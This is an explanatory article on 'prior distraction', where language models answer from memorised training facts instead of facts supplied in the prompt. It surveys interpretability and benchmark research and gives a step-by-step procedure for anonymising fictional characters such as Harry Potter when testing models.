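# Prior distraction in language models: whether they use the facts in the prompt or the facts they memorised

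## Two places an answer can come from

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its answer to a question can draw on what it learned in training or on what the person wrote in the request. Usually both lead to the same answer. Prior distraction is the error of answering from training when the two conflict and the request contains the fact on which the answer should rest. For example, a chatbot that plays Harry Potter may receive a description that departs from the novels and still answer as the Harry of the novels would.

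### Training and the prompt

A model consists largely of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, developers run an enormous amount of text through it and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next word, or part of a word. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) illustrates the result with the word "Harry". A trained model gives one probability to "Potter" as the next word, another to "Truman", and so on through its vocabulary. A selection rule picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the model predicts the next.

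The weights hold information about the training text, but nobody can look up a fact in them. Lemley and Cooper point out that even the people who build a model typically cannot tell exactly what it has retained or where. Researchers therefore find out by asking the model. *Memorised facts* are what a model can state about a subject from its training alone. If someone types only "Which house is Harry Potter in?" and the model answers "Gryffindor", then Harry's house is very probably among its memorised facts. Research papers call this parametric knowledge, because weights are also called parameters. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) defines it as the knowledge that a model acquires in training and holds in its weights.

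"Memorisation" also has a narrower technical meaning. Lemley and Cooper use it when a model gives such a high probability to a particular passage of its training text that it can reproduce the passage nearly word for word. A model can memorise a fact without memorising a passage in this sense. For example, it may have learned Harry's house from reviews, fan pages and encyclopaedia entries without being able to recite a page of the novels.

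The prompt is everything the model receives when it is used: the question, any instructions, and any documents or descriptions a user or developer has added. It does not change the weights. *Supplied facts* are what the prompt contains about the subject. In role-play, they usually come as a character profile, a short description of the person the model is to play. In tests of story comprehension, they come as a scene or a chapter. Adding such material is standard practice, as Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) note in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, and is meant to give the model information it would otherwise lack.

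### One question, three profiles

Suppose a prompt contains a profile of Harry Potter, followed by the question "Which house is Harry in?" In J. K. Rowling's novels, the answer is Gryffindor. This is a *canonical fact*, one that is true of a character in the original published work. If the model answers "Gryffindor" whatever the profile contains, the meaning of its answer depends on the profile.

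If a line in the profile places Harry in Gryffindor, the prompt agrees with what the model memorised. The answer is right, but nobody can tell from it which source the model used. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, call such a prompt supportive. They left this case out of their main results because models in their preliminary tests behaved much the same with the supporting text as without it. The case is harmless for the user, but it is a poor test of whether a model uses its profile, because a model that ignored the profile completely would get full marks.

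If we remove the line about the house, the profile still gives Harry's age, friends and scar, but a model that answers "Gryffindor" must be using its memory. People who checked a model's book summaries for *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) saw this happen. One summary used the fact that Leia is Anakin Skywalker's daughter, which is correct in *Star Wars* but was not in the passage. The model also drew on memory when summarising *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes*, a prequel to the *Hunger Games* trilogy, and wrongly included characters from the trilogy who do not appear in the prequel.

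Researchers can measure how much a name adds to a thin profile. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for personal AI assistants, uses characters from the sitcoms *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office* as stand-ins for users. The models had to predict each user's settings for 14 preferences in two contexts. The profiles covered occupation, living arrangement and relationships, but not personality or manner of speech. Models did better when the prompt included the character's name and show. When the profile was anonymised to hide who the character was, accuracy was 0.464, compared with 0.462 with no information about the user and 0.452 for chance. The profile alone was nearly useless for this task, so the advantage must have come almost entirely from what the models remembered about the shows.

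Models do not always fill gaps from memory, however. Cheng and colleagues also wrote questions that need one fact from the prompt and one from memory. For example, a model might be told that the imaginary Z-man comes from Earth and asked what shape his home planet is. They first confirmed that each model could supply the remembered fact. Yet on biology questions about made-up organisms, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 60% of the time when the prompt contained the other fact, compared with 36% when it contained no information. Four of the other five models also chose "unknown" more often when given the fact, while OpenAI's o1 chose it less often. The length of the supplied text may matter too. *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that with short texts, the remembered material in an answer had little in common with the supplied material, which suggests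 that the models were adding information and not just rephrasing.

Finally, suppose the profile places Harry in Ravenclaw. This is an *altered fact*, a supplied fact that contradicts the canonical one. The user may be writing an alternative version of the story and want Harry as described. If the model answers "Gryffindor", it is now wrong, even though the prompt contained the right answer. This error is prior distraction in the strict sense, because the model used a memorised fact when it should have used the supplied one. "Prior" refers to what the model learned before it received the prompt, which Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) call prior knowledge in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*.

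*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* reports a real instance. The researchers gave their model a version of *Harry Potter* in which many characters, including Voldemort, had new names. The model still turned "you-know-who" back into "Voldemort". As in the Ravenclaw example, the text used a new name and the model produced the original one. This is a single observation of a model from 2021, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

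The definition includes the words "should have followed" because memory is sometimes the better guide. If a user asks a model to check the sentence "The earth is flat", the model should answer from what it learned in training. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2026) sorts tasks by where the right answer should come from: the supplied passage, memory, or a report of both. Researchers use the term context-memory conflict whenever supplied and memorised facts give different answers, whichever the model uses. Prior distraction is narrower because it requires a task where the answer should come from the supplied facts. A character profile normally creates such a task, since its writer gets to define the character.

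A borderline case arises when a user adds the instruction "Answer from the profile alone" to a profile that doesn't mention Harry's house. The model should reply that the profile doesn't include this information, and if it answers "Gryffindor", it has broken the instruction. The mistake came from memory, but the memorised fact did not displace one in the prompt. This is better counted as unwanted gap-filling, because it shows only that the model had the fact in memory, whereas an altered fact shows which of two available answers the model used.

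### Errors with other causes

A model can also get Harry's house wrong without drawing on memory, by using the wrong part of the prompt. If the prompt contains the Ravenclaw profile and a sentence about his schoolmate Cedric, who is in Hufflepuff, the model might answer "Hufflepuff". Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied this weakness with school arithmetic problems in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, and Claire will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. They added a sentence about the age of Claire's father twenty years earlier, which does not affect the answer. Of the problems that the models of the time could solve in their original form, they solved at most 18% consistently, whichever kind of irrelevant sentence was added. Niu, Yuan and colleagues later found, in *Llama See, Llama Do*, that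 models give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one, which may be one mechanism behind this weakness.

Deleting the irrelevant sentence removes that kind of distraction, and telling the model to ignore the sentence helped in experiments by Shi and colleagues. Prior distraction comes from memorised facts, so there is no such sentence to delete. The closest equivalent in the prompt is the name "Harry Potter", so researchers who want to know what memory contributes remove it.

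Test leakage also involves memory, but the model can recall the answer key itself, because the test's questions and answers got into the training text. *Hubble* (2025), a study of memorisation in language models, counts leakage among the risks of memorisation but notes that memorisation also helps with tasks that need factual knowledge. Leaked answers tend to depend on the exact wording of the question. Augenstein describes drastic drops in performance after small changes to the wording of well-known tests. Memorised facts about Harry are less tied to any one phrasing. A question about his house written this morning cannot have leaked, but it can still draw "Gryffindor" from a model whose prompt puts him in Ravenclaw. Leakage also usually inflates test scores, while prior distraction usually lowers them.

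A model can also invent an answer. If it answers "Hawthorn", a house that appears in neither the profile nor the novels, it has used neither source. Invention is harder to tell from memory when the answer happens to be true. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, caution that a model can complete a factual sentence correctly without recalling the fact. A model with only a vague grasp of the novels might choose "Gryffindor" because it is the best-known house at Hogwarts. A closed-book test, which poses the question without the supplied text, catches some of these guesses, particularly if the researcher words the question in several ways and checks whether the answer stays the same.

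### Why famous characters make good test subjects

A researcher can observe memory overriding a prompt only when the prompt is about a subject the model has memorised well. Du and colleagues give the example of a prompt in which Harry hugs Voldemort, followed by a question about how friendly the two are. They expect the rivalry the model has learned to strongly influence its answer. If Susie hugs Alia instead, the model can base its answer only on the hug.

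Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book when given only the opening words of its first chapter. Most of the models, however, had not memorised most of the books word for word. A model can still learn facts about a famous character without memorising the novel, because those facts circulate much more widely than the text. But a model may not have learned a fact even if the character is famous, so a careful study checks which facts each model has memorised.

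Fiction also offers facts that don't change. Augenstein distinguishes static facts from those that change over time and those that people dispute. Facts about living people often change, so an answer from memory may be out of date. Harry's Hogwarts house is fixed in the published novels, where anyone can check it. Adaptations can differ from the books (Harry's eyes are green in the books and blue in the films), so researchers have to decide which work counts as the original.

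The last advantage of fictional characters is that researchers can change a character's name without making the description false. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) changes a profile line about Harry Potter's friends Ron and Hermione into one about the friends of an "anonymous character". The friends keep their names, which is an obvious clue to who the character is. Results are harder to interpret when a real person is renamed, because the description may no longer be true of anyone. Researchers can also invent new characters. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared 109 characters from well-known films, dramas and animations with 102 newly invented ones, about whom no model could have learned anything in training.

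### Users whose facts are unusual

Many people give a model facts of their own and expect it to use them. These facts may be newer than the model's training, as Sun and colleagues observe, or different from what most people write. For example, a tenant might paste in a lease with a five-month notice period and ask when to give notice. If the model assumed the more common one or three months, its answer would read just as smoothly, and the tenant might not notice the mistake. A tenant with a standard lease would get the right answer even if the model ignored the document. The errors therefore fall on people with unusual circumstances, and a test made up of ordinary cases will miss these errors.

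Prior distraction still affects recent models. Sun and colleagues told the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 to answer from a passage alone. Its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower when the passage contradicted the model's memorised facts with an implausible claim than when the two agreed. One passage, for example, blamed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, on an alien dance party. A five-month notice period is far more plausible, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a tenant would get a wrong answer.

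Augenstein adds that the documents search systems retrieve rarely contradict what a model has memorised, and that artificial tests exaggerate the importance of such contradictions. But those documents are mostly public writing, much like the text models train on. A private lease or a half-finished novel is less likely to match what the model has memorised.

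## How a familiar name changes what the model answers

A two-word name such as "Harry Potter" in a page-long profile can change the model's answer to a question about any fact it has memorised about Harry. The name triggers recall of those facts, while the rest of the prompt pushes the model towards the supplied ones. Researchers have traced both effects inside small models and measured how far each shifts the answer.

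### From the name to the answer

A model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to them using two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one token's list to another's, and they are the only way an early word can affect a later one. Feed-forward blocks work on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the list for the prompt's last token.

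Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two early open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". First, feed-forward blocks in the early layers add facts about the subject to the vector at the last token of its name. Next, information about the kind of fact needed moves from the words "is owned by" to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in later layers extract the matching fact from the name's vector and copy it to the prompt's last token.

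The first step brings up far more than the question needs. When the researchers translated GPT-2's list for "Iron Man" back into words, the top-scoring words included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Tony", "Stark" and "armor". Blocking the route from the name to the last token in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. The study covered only questions that the models answered correctly, and the final step appeared in about 70% of them, so some recall works differently.

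The model must also recognise the name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found internal signals in Google's Gemma 2 models that separate names the model can recall facts about from names it can't. One signal responds to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Strengthening the signal for unknown names made the model refuse to answer a question about a well-known basketball player, while strengthening the signal for known names made it invent facts about a player who does not exist. The signal for unknown names weakens the attention heads that would normally fetch facts from the name.

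A pseudonym probably interrupts recall at the same point. But other details in a profile can still reveal who the character is, so researchers also test recognition directly. One such test is name cloze, in which the model must fill in a name removed from a passage.

Supplied facts reach the last token by a similar route. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave models prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" When GPT-2 XL gave the memorised answer ("Paris" in this example), blocking the route from the supplied city to the last token made that answer more probable. Blocking the route from the country's name in the same sentence made it less probable.

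A sentence that contains an altered fact can therefore help the model recall the original one. In "Harry is in Ravenclaw", the word "Ravenclaw" makes the model more likely to answer "Ravenclaw", while "Harry" makes it more likely to answer "Gryffindor". If a researcher replaces "Harry" with a name the model doesn't recognise, the first effect remains and the second should mostly disappear.

### Measuring the pull of a context and the resistance of a name

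Du and colleagues turned this competition into two measures. The persuasion score captures how far one particular context shifts the model's answers to a question:

$$\psi(c, q(e)) = \sum_{a} p(a \mid c, q(e)) \, \log \frac{p(a \mid c, q(e))}{p(a \mid q(e))}$$

Here $e$ is an entity (a person, place or other named thing), $q(e)$ is a question about it, and the context $c$ is the text placed before the question. The sum runs over every possible answer $a$. $p(a \mid c, q(e))$ is the probability of an answer after that context, and $p(a \mid q(e))$ is its average probability over all contexts. The score is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. It is zero if the context doesn't change the probabilities, and grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more.

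The susceptibility score captures how easily contexts in general shift the answers about one entity. It is the average persuasion score over contexts:

$$\chi(q(e)) = \sum_{c} p(c)\, \psi(c, q(e)) = I(C; A \mid q(e)) = H(A \mid q(e)) - H(A \mid C, q(e))$$

The weight $p(c)$ is the probability of context $c$. The variables $C$ and $A$ are the context and the answer, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which learning the context reduces uncertainty about the answer. A score of zero means no context makes any difference.

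Suppose the only possible answers are Gryffindor and Ravenclaw, and the context is equally likely to place the student in either house. The numbers below are invented.

| | Harry Potter | A made-up student |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Gryffindor" after the Gryffindor sentence | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Probability of "Gryffindor" after the Ravenclaw sentence | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Average of the two | 0.90 | 0.50 |
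| Persuasion score of the Gryffindor sentence | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Persuasion score of the Ravenclaw sentence | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Susceptibility score | 0.04 | 0.49 |

For Harry, the Ravenclaw sentence scores 0.82 × log(0.82/0.90) + 0.18 × log(0.18/0.10), or −0.076 + 0.106 = 0.03 nats. The made-up student's susceptibility is about twelve times Harry's, because the model has no information about that student except the sentence.

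In this example, the Gryffindor sentence has a higher persuasion score for Harry than the Ravenclaw sentence, although it only confirms what the model has memorised. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) point out that the score measures the size of a shift but not its direction. They propose a score that measures the shift towards a chosen target answer. In its simplest form, it is the target's probability with the context minus its probability without it. If the model gives "Ravenclaw" a probability of 0.10 when it sees only the question about Harry, the Ravenclaw sentence scores +0.08 for that target and the Gryffindor sentence scores −0.08.

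They also asked Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, about official languages after giving it false statements. Some of these statements made the supplied answer much more probable without making it the model's first choice. A test that counts only final answers would record no effect in these cases.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Du and colleagues applied their measures to Pythia, a family of open models from 2023 whose training text is public. For each of 122 kinds of fact, such as a country's official language, they asked about 50 real entities and 50 invented ones, placing 600 different contexts before the questions. In the version with 6.9 billion weights, answers about real entities were significantly less susceptible to context than answers about invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds with open questions, and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. The difference generally grew with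 model size, and the smallest model showed none.

Familiarity therefore made these models harder to sway, but only for about half the kinds of fact. The researchers suspect that for the other kinds, the model did not strongly remember the entities they had sampled. Susceptibility was also only weakly correlated (−0.23) with how often an entity appeared near its answer in the training text. Frequently mentioned entities mostly had low susceptibility scores, while rarely mentioned ones had both high and low scores.

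In one of their smaller tests, contexts swayed the model less about famous pairs of enemies than about famous pairs of friends, with both wordings they tried. This fits their example of Harry hugging Voldemort.

These scores are estimates. The researchers looked only at the first token of each answer, and a different set of contexts would have given different values.

### What a real name adds without any supplied facts

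Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026), in *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, measured how real names affect a model's answers when the prompt contains no supporting facts. The paper is mainly about QLoRA, a memory-efficient way to train an existing model further. To find out how much Qwen3-4B could already answer before this training, they asked it about shops, roads and other places in 14 small cities, using real names in one version of the questions and placeholders such as "C-TRAIN-001" in the other.

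On the facts the researchers planned to teach, the model's answer exactly matched the right one 8.10% of the time with real names and 2.43% with placeholders. They also compared the probability the model gave the right answer with the probability it gave each of five wrong answers, which were of the same type where possible. The right answer had the higher probability in 71.23% of comparisons with real names and 58.46% with placeholders, compared with 50% by chance.

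The second result, the comparison of probabilities, is better evidence that names matter. The researchers put the exact-match score from guessing at roughly 6.68%, so even 8.10% is barely above chance. The placeholder score is below chance, which suggests that the model often failed to give an answer in the expected form. The comparison of probabilities does not depend on what the model writes, and it still shows a gap of almost 13 percentage points.

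However, that gap need not come from memory of the places. Someone who has never heard of a shop called "Station Pharmacy" can still infer its type and probable location from the name. A placeholder removes these clues as well as any link to what the model has memorised. The same problem arises with a character whose name suggests a gender, a nationality or a period.

### Attention heads for memory and for context

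If separate attention heads carry memorised facts and facts from the prompt, adjusting those heads should change the model's answer. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) tried this in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. They gave the model prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for Poland's capital. For each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b, they calculated whether its output favoured the memorised city or the one in the prompt.

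They then multiplied the output of one attention head that promoted memorised answers by −0.7 to reverse its effect. Across 62,992 pairs of countries and cities, the share of answers taken from the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share of memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the head instead raised the share of memorised answers only to 50%.

The head appears to handle geography rather than memory in general. It mostly promoted geographical words, and the same adjustment failed on a collection of facts about many subjects.

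Jin and colleagues found groups of such heads in the later layers and named them memory heads and context heads. They switched off some heads from one group at a time in eight models with up to 13 billion weights. On questions about capitals, switching off context heads raised the average use of memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and switching off memory heads raised the average use of the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. Heads chosen using capitals also worked for official languages, countries and continents, which are all geographical too. Li, Chen and Tong (*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, 2025) later found that heads chosen this way did not work for company headquarters.

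Li and colleagues also challenged the idea that each attention head has a fixed role. Their dataset, ParaConflict, covers six kinds of fact, including who wrote a book and which sport an athlete plays. Each question comes with no conflicting text, with one false sentence, or with a coherent passage that supports the false claim. The table gives the average percentage of questions that the model answered with the true, memorised fact.

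| Model | No conflict | One false sentence | False passage | One sentence, told to use memory | Passage, told to use memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 | 55.0 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.7 | 11.0 | 0.4 | 70.1 | 3.7 |

Models almost never answered from memory when given a ParaConflict passage, every part of which supports the false claim. This result may not carry over to a long character profile. A profile of Harry with one altered line surrounds that line with canonical facts, which may strengthen the model's recall of the original.

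Replacing the sentence with a passage also changed what individual heads did. In Gemma, the researchers ranked heads by how much switching each one off raised the probability of the supplied capital when the prompt contained one false sentence. For two of the top four heads, switching the head off lowered that probability when the prompt contained a passage. For one of these, the effect changed from an increase of 0.13 to a decrease of 0.17.

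Switching off more heads did not always have a larger effect. With a false passage in the prompt, the memorised answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the most effective head raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Each head depends on the output of earlier layers, so switching one off can change what later heads do.

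Li and colleagues show with a simplified two-layer model how one head can serve both sources. It gives the memorised answer when

$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

and otherwise copies the answer from the prompt. $C_1$ sets how much attention the head pays to the supplied answer, and $C_3$ how strongly it copies what it finds there. $C_2$ sets how much attention it pays to the subject's name, and $C_4$ how strongly it turns that name into the memorised fact. Training on both tasks gives the same head all four values, and which side wins depends on their relative sizes. The researchers link this to the finding by Yu and colleagues that Pythia gave the memorised capital more often for countries that appeared more often in its training text.

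They also devised a more reliable way to shift the balance. The method runs the model once to record the outputs of a few chosen attention heads, then runs it again with scaled copies of those outputs added. With a false passage in the prompt, this raised the rate at which Gemma gave the memorised answer from 0.2% to 73.4%, so most of the memorised facts were still recoverable even though the passage had changed the model's answers.

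### The influence of the prior inside Llama 3

Memory can also distract a model when the task involves no facts about a subject. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, studied the chat version of Llama 3 8B on three tasks that each have one right answer: counting letters, forming acronyms and decoding words whose letters have all been shifted along the alphabet. The prior in these tasks is a preference for common words and numbers. In one example, the model decoded all seven letters of "infidel" correctly and then answered "infield".

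To locate this preference in the model, the researchers first asked it to guess the answer without seeing the coded word, which ranked the candidate words by the prior alone. They then gave it the real questions and worked out what each layer would have predicted if it had been the last. In most layers, these predictions correlated with the prior either on every question or on none. The researchers conclude that only some layers encode the prior. But they counted any statistically significant correlation, and with many candidate words even a weak correlation can be significant. The pattern is therefore better evidence of where the prior is detectable than of how much each layer contributes to the error.

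Adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt raised accuracy from 11.5% to 49.2% on counting and from 12.8% to 46.3% on acronyms. On the cipher, accuracy rose only from 31.9% to 34.5%. The instruction contains no information about the answer, so the model must already have been able to solve many of the counting and acronym questions it had got wrong.

Training a single layer further worked better, with accuracies of 72.3% on counting, 99.9% on acronyms and 99.4% on the cipher. The model could not have learned the test answers from that training, because none of them appeared in it. It may still have become better at the tasks themselves, because the same method brought smaller gains on tasks where the prior has little influence.

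Zhang and colleagues also tried a more direct intervention. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) had reported that a single direction in a model's internal numbers may govern whether it follows the prompt or its memory. When they pushed Llama 3 along that direction towards the prompt, accuracy fell to 9.5% on counting and 3.9% on acronyms. A control that works for conflicting facts may not work for a preference for common words, and the two kinds of distraction may have different mechanisms.

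### From small models to large ones

The experiments on heads and layers show that memorised and supplied answers can compete inside a model, and that changing particular components can switch which one the model gives. They don't identify the parts responsible for prior distraction, and even the number of heads that matter depends on the method used to choose them. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which studied contradictions within a model's own memory, found that some methods needed many more heads than others to change the answer.

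This kind of work requires access to a model's weights, and most of it uses models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) mainly studied a Llama model with 8 billion weights and repeated its main analyses on an OpenAI model with 20 billion. The patterns were similar in both, which is some evidence that they are not specific to one design.

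Trends among small models are a poor guide to larger ones. In Pythia, the prompt generally had less influence on answers about familiar names as the models grew, but Fouilhé, Asher and Muller found in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) that the effect of a name's frequency disappeared in Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion weights. They suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare entities well. If so, an obscure character could distract a large model as much as a famous one.

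## How to hide who a character is

To measure how a name affects a model's answers, researchers give the model the same item twice, once with the original names and once with replacements. Replacing the names may not hide who a character is, because the anonymised version must keep every fact that the question depends on, and some of those facts can identify the character as surely as the name does.

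### Anonymised text before chatbots

*Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015) turned CNN and Daily Mail news articles into reading tests. The model read an article and filled in a name missing from a sentence about it. The researchers noticed that a model could sometimes do this without reading the article. For example, if the missing word was something people try to cure, a program that had learned only which words the Daily Mail tends to use together would answer "cancer".

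They therefore used software to find all the expressions in an article that referred to the same person or thing and replaced them with a marker such as "ent212". They also shuffled the markers every time a model loaded an article, so that nothing the model learned about "ent212" in one article would help with the next.

Chen, Chu and colleagues (2021) did the same for television in *SummScreen*. They paired transcripts of episodes with recaps written by people, then made a version in which each character had a random label that changed from episode to episode. They worried that a model trained on a show would describe what its characters typically do instead of what they did in the episode being summarised.

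The results of one of their simplest baselines suggest that the worry was justified. The baseline finds the most similar transcript among the training episodes and returns that episode's recap. On a collection of 88 shows, it scored 43.3 out of 100 for mentioning the right characters and pairs of characters when the text had real names, and 8.3 when it had random labels. Most of its apparent success with characters therefore came from the same people recurring across episodes. Its score for overlap in wording fell much less, from 18.6 to 15.3.

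Both projects guarded against habits a model learns while training for the test. Today's language models have also memorised facts in pretraining, which makes a character's identity harder to hide.

### The procedure

In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) tried to detect whether a model knows a subject by comparing its internal numbers for a question with those for an anonymised copy. Their Harry Potter table contains 83 replacement rules. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 helped them extend an earlier list, but a simple script makes the substitutions. For a role-play or comprehension test, the whole procedure has seven steps.

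1. List every name, alias, title, place and invented term in the profile, the question and the expected answer. Include phrases that work as names, such as "the Boy Who Lived".
2. Fix one replacement for each entry and use it everywhere. Aliases need some thought. If a story conceals for a while that Tom Riddle is Lord Voldemort, a shared replacement would give the secret away, so each alias needs its own.
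3. Substitute the longest strings first. If a script changes "Hermione" to "Vera" before it looks for "Hermione Granger", it produces "Vera Granger" and the surname survives. The script should also match whole words only. Otherwise, a rule that turns "Ron" into "Sam" and ignores capital letters would turn "wrong" into "wSamg".
4. Keep relationships and events intact. If an identifying detail has to go, remove it from the named version as well, so that the two versions still differ only in their names.
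5. Check that someone who reads only the anonymised text can still answer the question. Some questions cannot survive the change. In the novels, the letters of "Tom Marvolo Riddle" rearrange to spell "I am Lord Voldemort", and no ordinary pseudonym will preserve that.
6. Test whether the model still recognises the source. Ask it which character and work the text describes, then run a closed-book test with the anonymised question.
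7. Restore the original names before scoring if the scorer needs them. A script that checks for "Ravenclaw" will reject a correct answer that uses the replacement. If another language model grades the answers, it is safer to keep the replacements, because the original names could trigger the grader's own memory.

A model can score well on the closed-book test in step 6 even when the questions are about whole books. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* tested GPT-3 on questions about books and film scripts. Without a summary of the work, the largest version beat the best published results on every measure but one, where it came very close. Those questions contained the original names. If a model does nearly as well on the anonymised questions, either something other than the names prompted its memory or the answers are easy to guess.

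### A worked example

Here is a short profile with one altered fact, Harry's house:

> Harry Potter is a fifteen-year-old Hogwarts student in Ravenclaw. Lord Voldemort killed his parents in an attack that left Harry with a scar shaped like a lightning bolt. Strangers call him the Boy Who Lived. His closest friends are Hermione Granger and Ron Weasley. He plays Quidditch and trusts his headmaster, Albus Dumbledore.

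The question is "Which house is Harry in?" Seven of the rules below come from the 83-rule table, and the other three were made up for this example. The rules are listed from the longest original string to the shortest, the order in which the script applies them.

| Original | Replacement | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
| the Boy Who Lived | the Spared Child | Invented here |
| Hermione Granger | Vera Ashwood | Peleg and colleagues |
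| Albus Dumbledore | Headmaster Voss | Peleg and colleagues |
| Lord Voldemort | Dark Emperor Mordax | Peleg and colleagues |
| Harry Potter | Alex Ryden | Peleg and colleagues |
| Ron Weasley | Sam Coldridge | Peleg and colleagues |
| Ravenclaw | Stonemere | Invented here |
| Quidditch | Broomball | Peleg and colleagues |
| Hogwarts | Crystal Academy | Peleg and colleagues |
| Harry | Alex | Invented here |

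The script produces this:

> Alex Ryden is a fifteen-year-old student at Crystal Academy and belongs to Stonemere. His parents died when Dark Emperor Mordax attacked the family. The attack left Alex with a scar shaped like a lightning bolt, and strangers call him the Spared Child. His closest friends are Vera Ashwood and Sam Coldridge. Alex plays Broomball and trusts Headmaster Voss.

The question becomes "Which house is Alex in?", and the right answer becomes "Stonemere". A person still has to read the result, because a replacement that includes a title can produce clumsy phrases like "His headmaster, Headmaster Voss", which should be "His headmaster, Voss".

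Most people who know the novels would also recognise this boy at once. He is an orphan with a lightning-bolt scar who attends a boarding school and has two close friends and a dark emperor for an enemy. Some of the replacements make him easier to recognise, since "Dark Emperor" is close to "Dark Lord", another of Voldemort's titles, and "Broomball" still mentions brooms.

The question is only about the house, so the profile doesn't need the scar. The researcher could change the description to "a scar on his forehead", which is less distinctive, or cut the sentence, which would be safer. Either way, the researcher should edit the named version too.

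If the model answers "Gryffindor" to the anonymised question, it has almost certainly recognised Harry, because neither the profile nor the question contains that word. The answer "Stonemere" is less informative, because a model that recognised Harry but followed the profile would also give it. Step 6 is therefore a separate question about recognition.

A replacement table can also leave an item unchanged. Peleg and colleagues applied theirs to 96 questions and answers about the novels, and 11 contained nothing in the table. In a test of the name effect, the named and anonymised versions of those 11 items would be identical, so their expected name effect would be zero whatever the model remembers. Including them would shrink the average effect by about 11%.

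### Labels, familiar names and foreign names

The replacement affects the answer too, so the choice matters.

| Replacement for "Harry Potter" | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, such as "Character A" | Suggests no nationality, class or period | The text reads oddly, and several labels are easy to mix up |
| A pseudonym from the same culture, such as "Alex Ryden" | Fits the setting and reads naturally | The name may belong to someone else, or echo the original |
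| A pseudonym from another culture, such as "Kenji Tanaka" | Unlikely to echo the original | Adds a background that the profile never mentions |

Placeholders hide a character's identity most thoroughly, but they can lower a score for reasons unrelated to memory. Chen and colleagues trained a summariser on the transcript lines most relevant to each human-written recap. On their collection of 88 shows, its score for characters was 47.3 with real names and 11.3 with random labels. When they added transcripts from ten soap operas to the training material, the scores rose to 50.1 and 52.9. The labels still hid who everyone was, so the earlier gap was mostly due to too little training with labels.

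Current models have had far more training and probably handle "Character A" better, but a researcher should still check. They can test a model on newly invented characters and compare its scores when the characters have ordinary names and when they have labels. Since the model can't have memorised anything about these characters, any difference must come from the labels.

A placeholder can also reveal too much about a character. In one part of their work, Peleg and colleagues replaced Harry with "[THE PROTAGONIST]" and Voldemort with "[THE ANTAGONIST]". These labels identify the villain, which would ruin a question about whether a character can be trusted. A label like "Character B" would avoid the problem.

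Pseudonyms keep the text natural, but an invented name may already belong to somebody. Peleg and colleagues list five substitutes for Harry Potter, one of which, Marcus Cole, is also a character in the 1990s television series *Babylon 5*. Their substitutes for Luke Skywalker include "Kai Starborn" and "Taran Skyes", which still sound like names from a space adventure. It is worth asking the model who each pseudonym is before using it.

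A name from another culture is less likely to resemble the original, but it changes what the model may infer about the character. If Harry becomes Kenji Tanaka and stays at a British boarding school, the model may add a family history abroad or change how he speaks. A difference in scores could then reflect what the model associates with Japanese names. For most tests, a plain pseudonym that fits the setting is better. Names from another culture are useful for checking whether the result depends on the names chosen.

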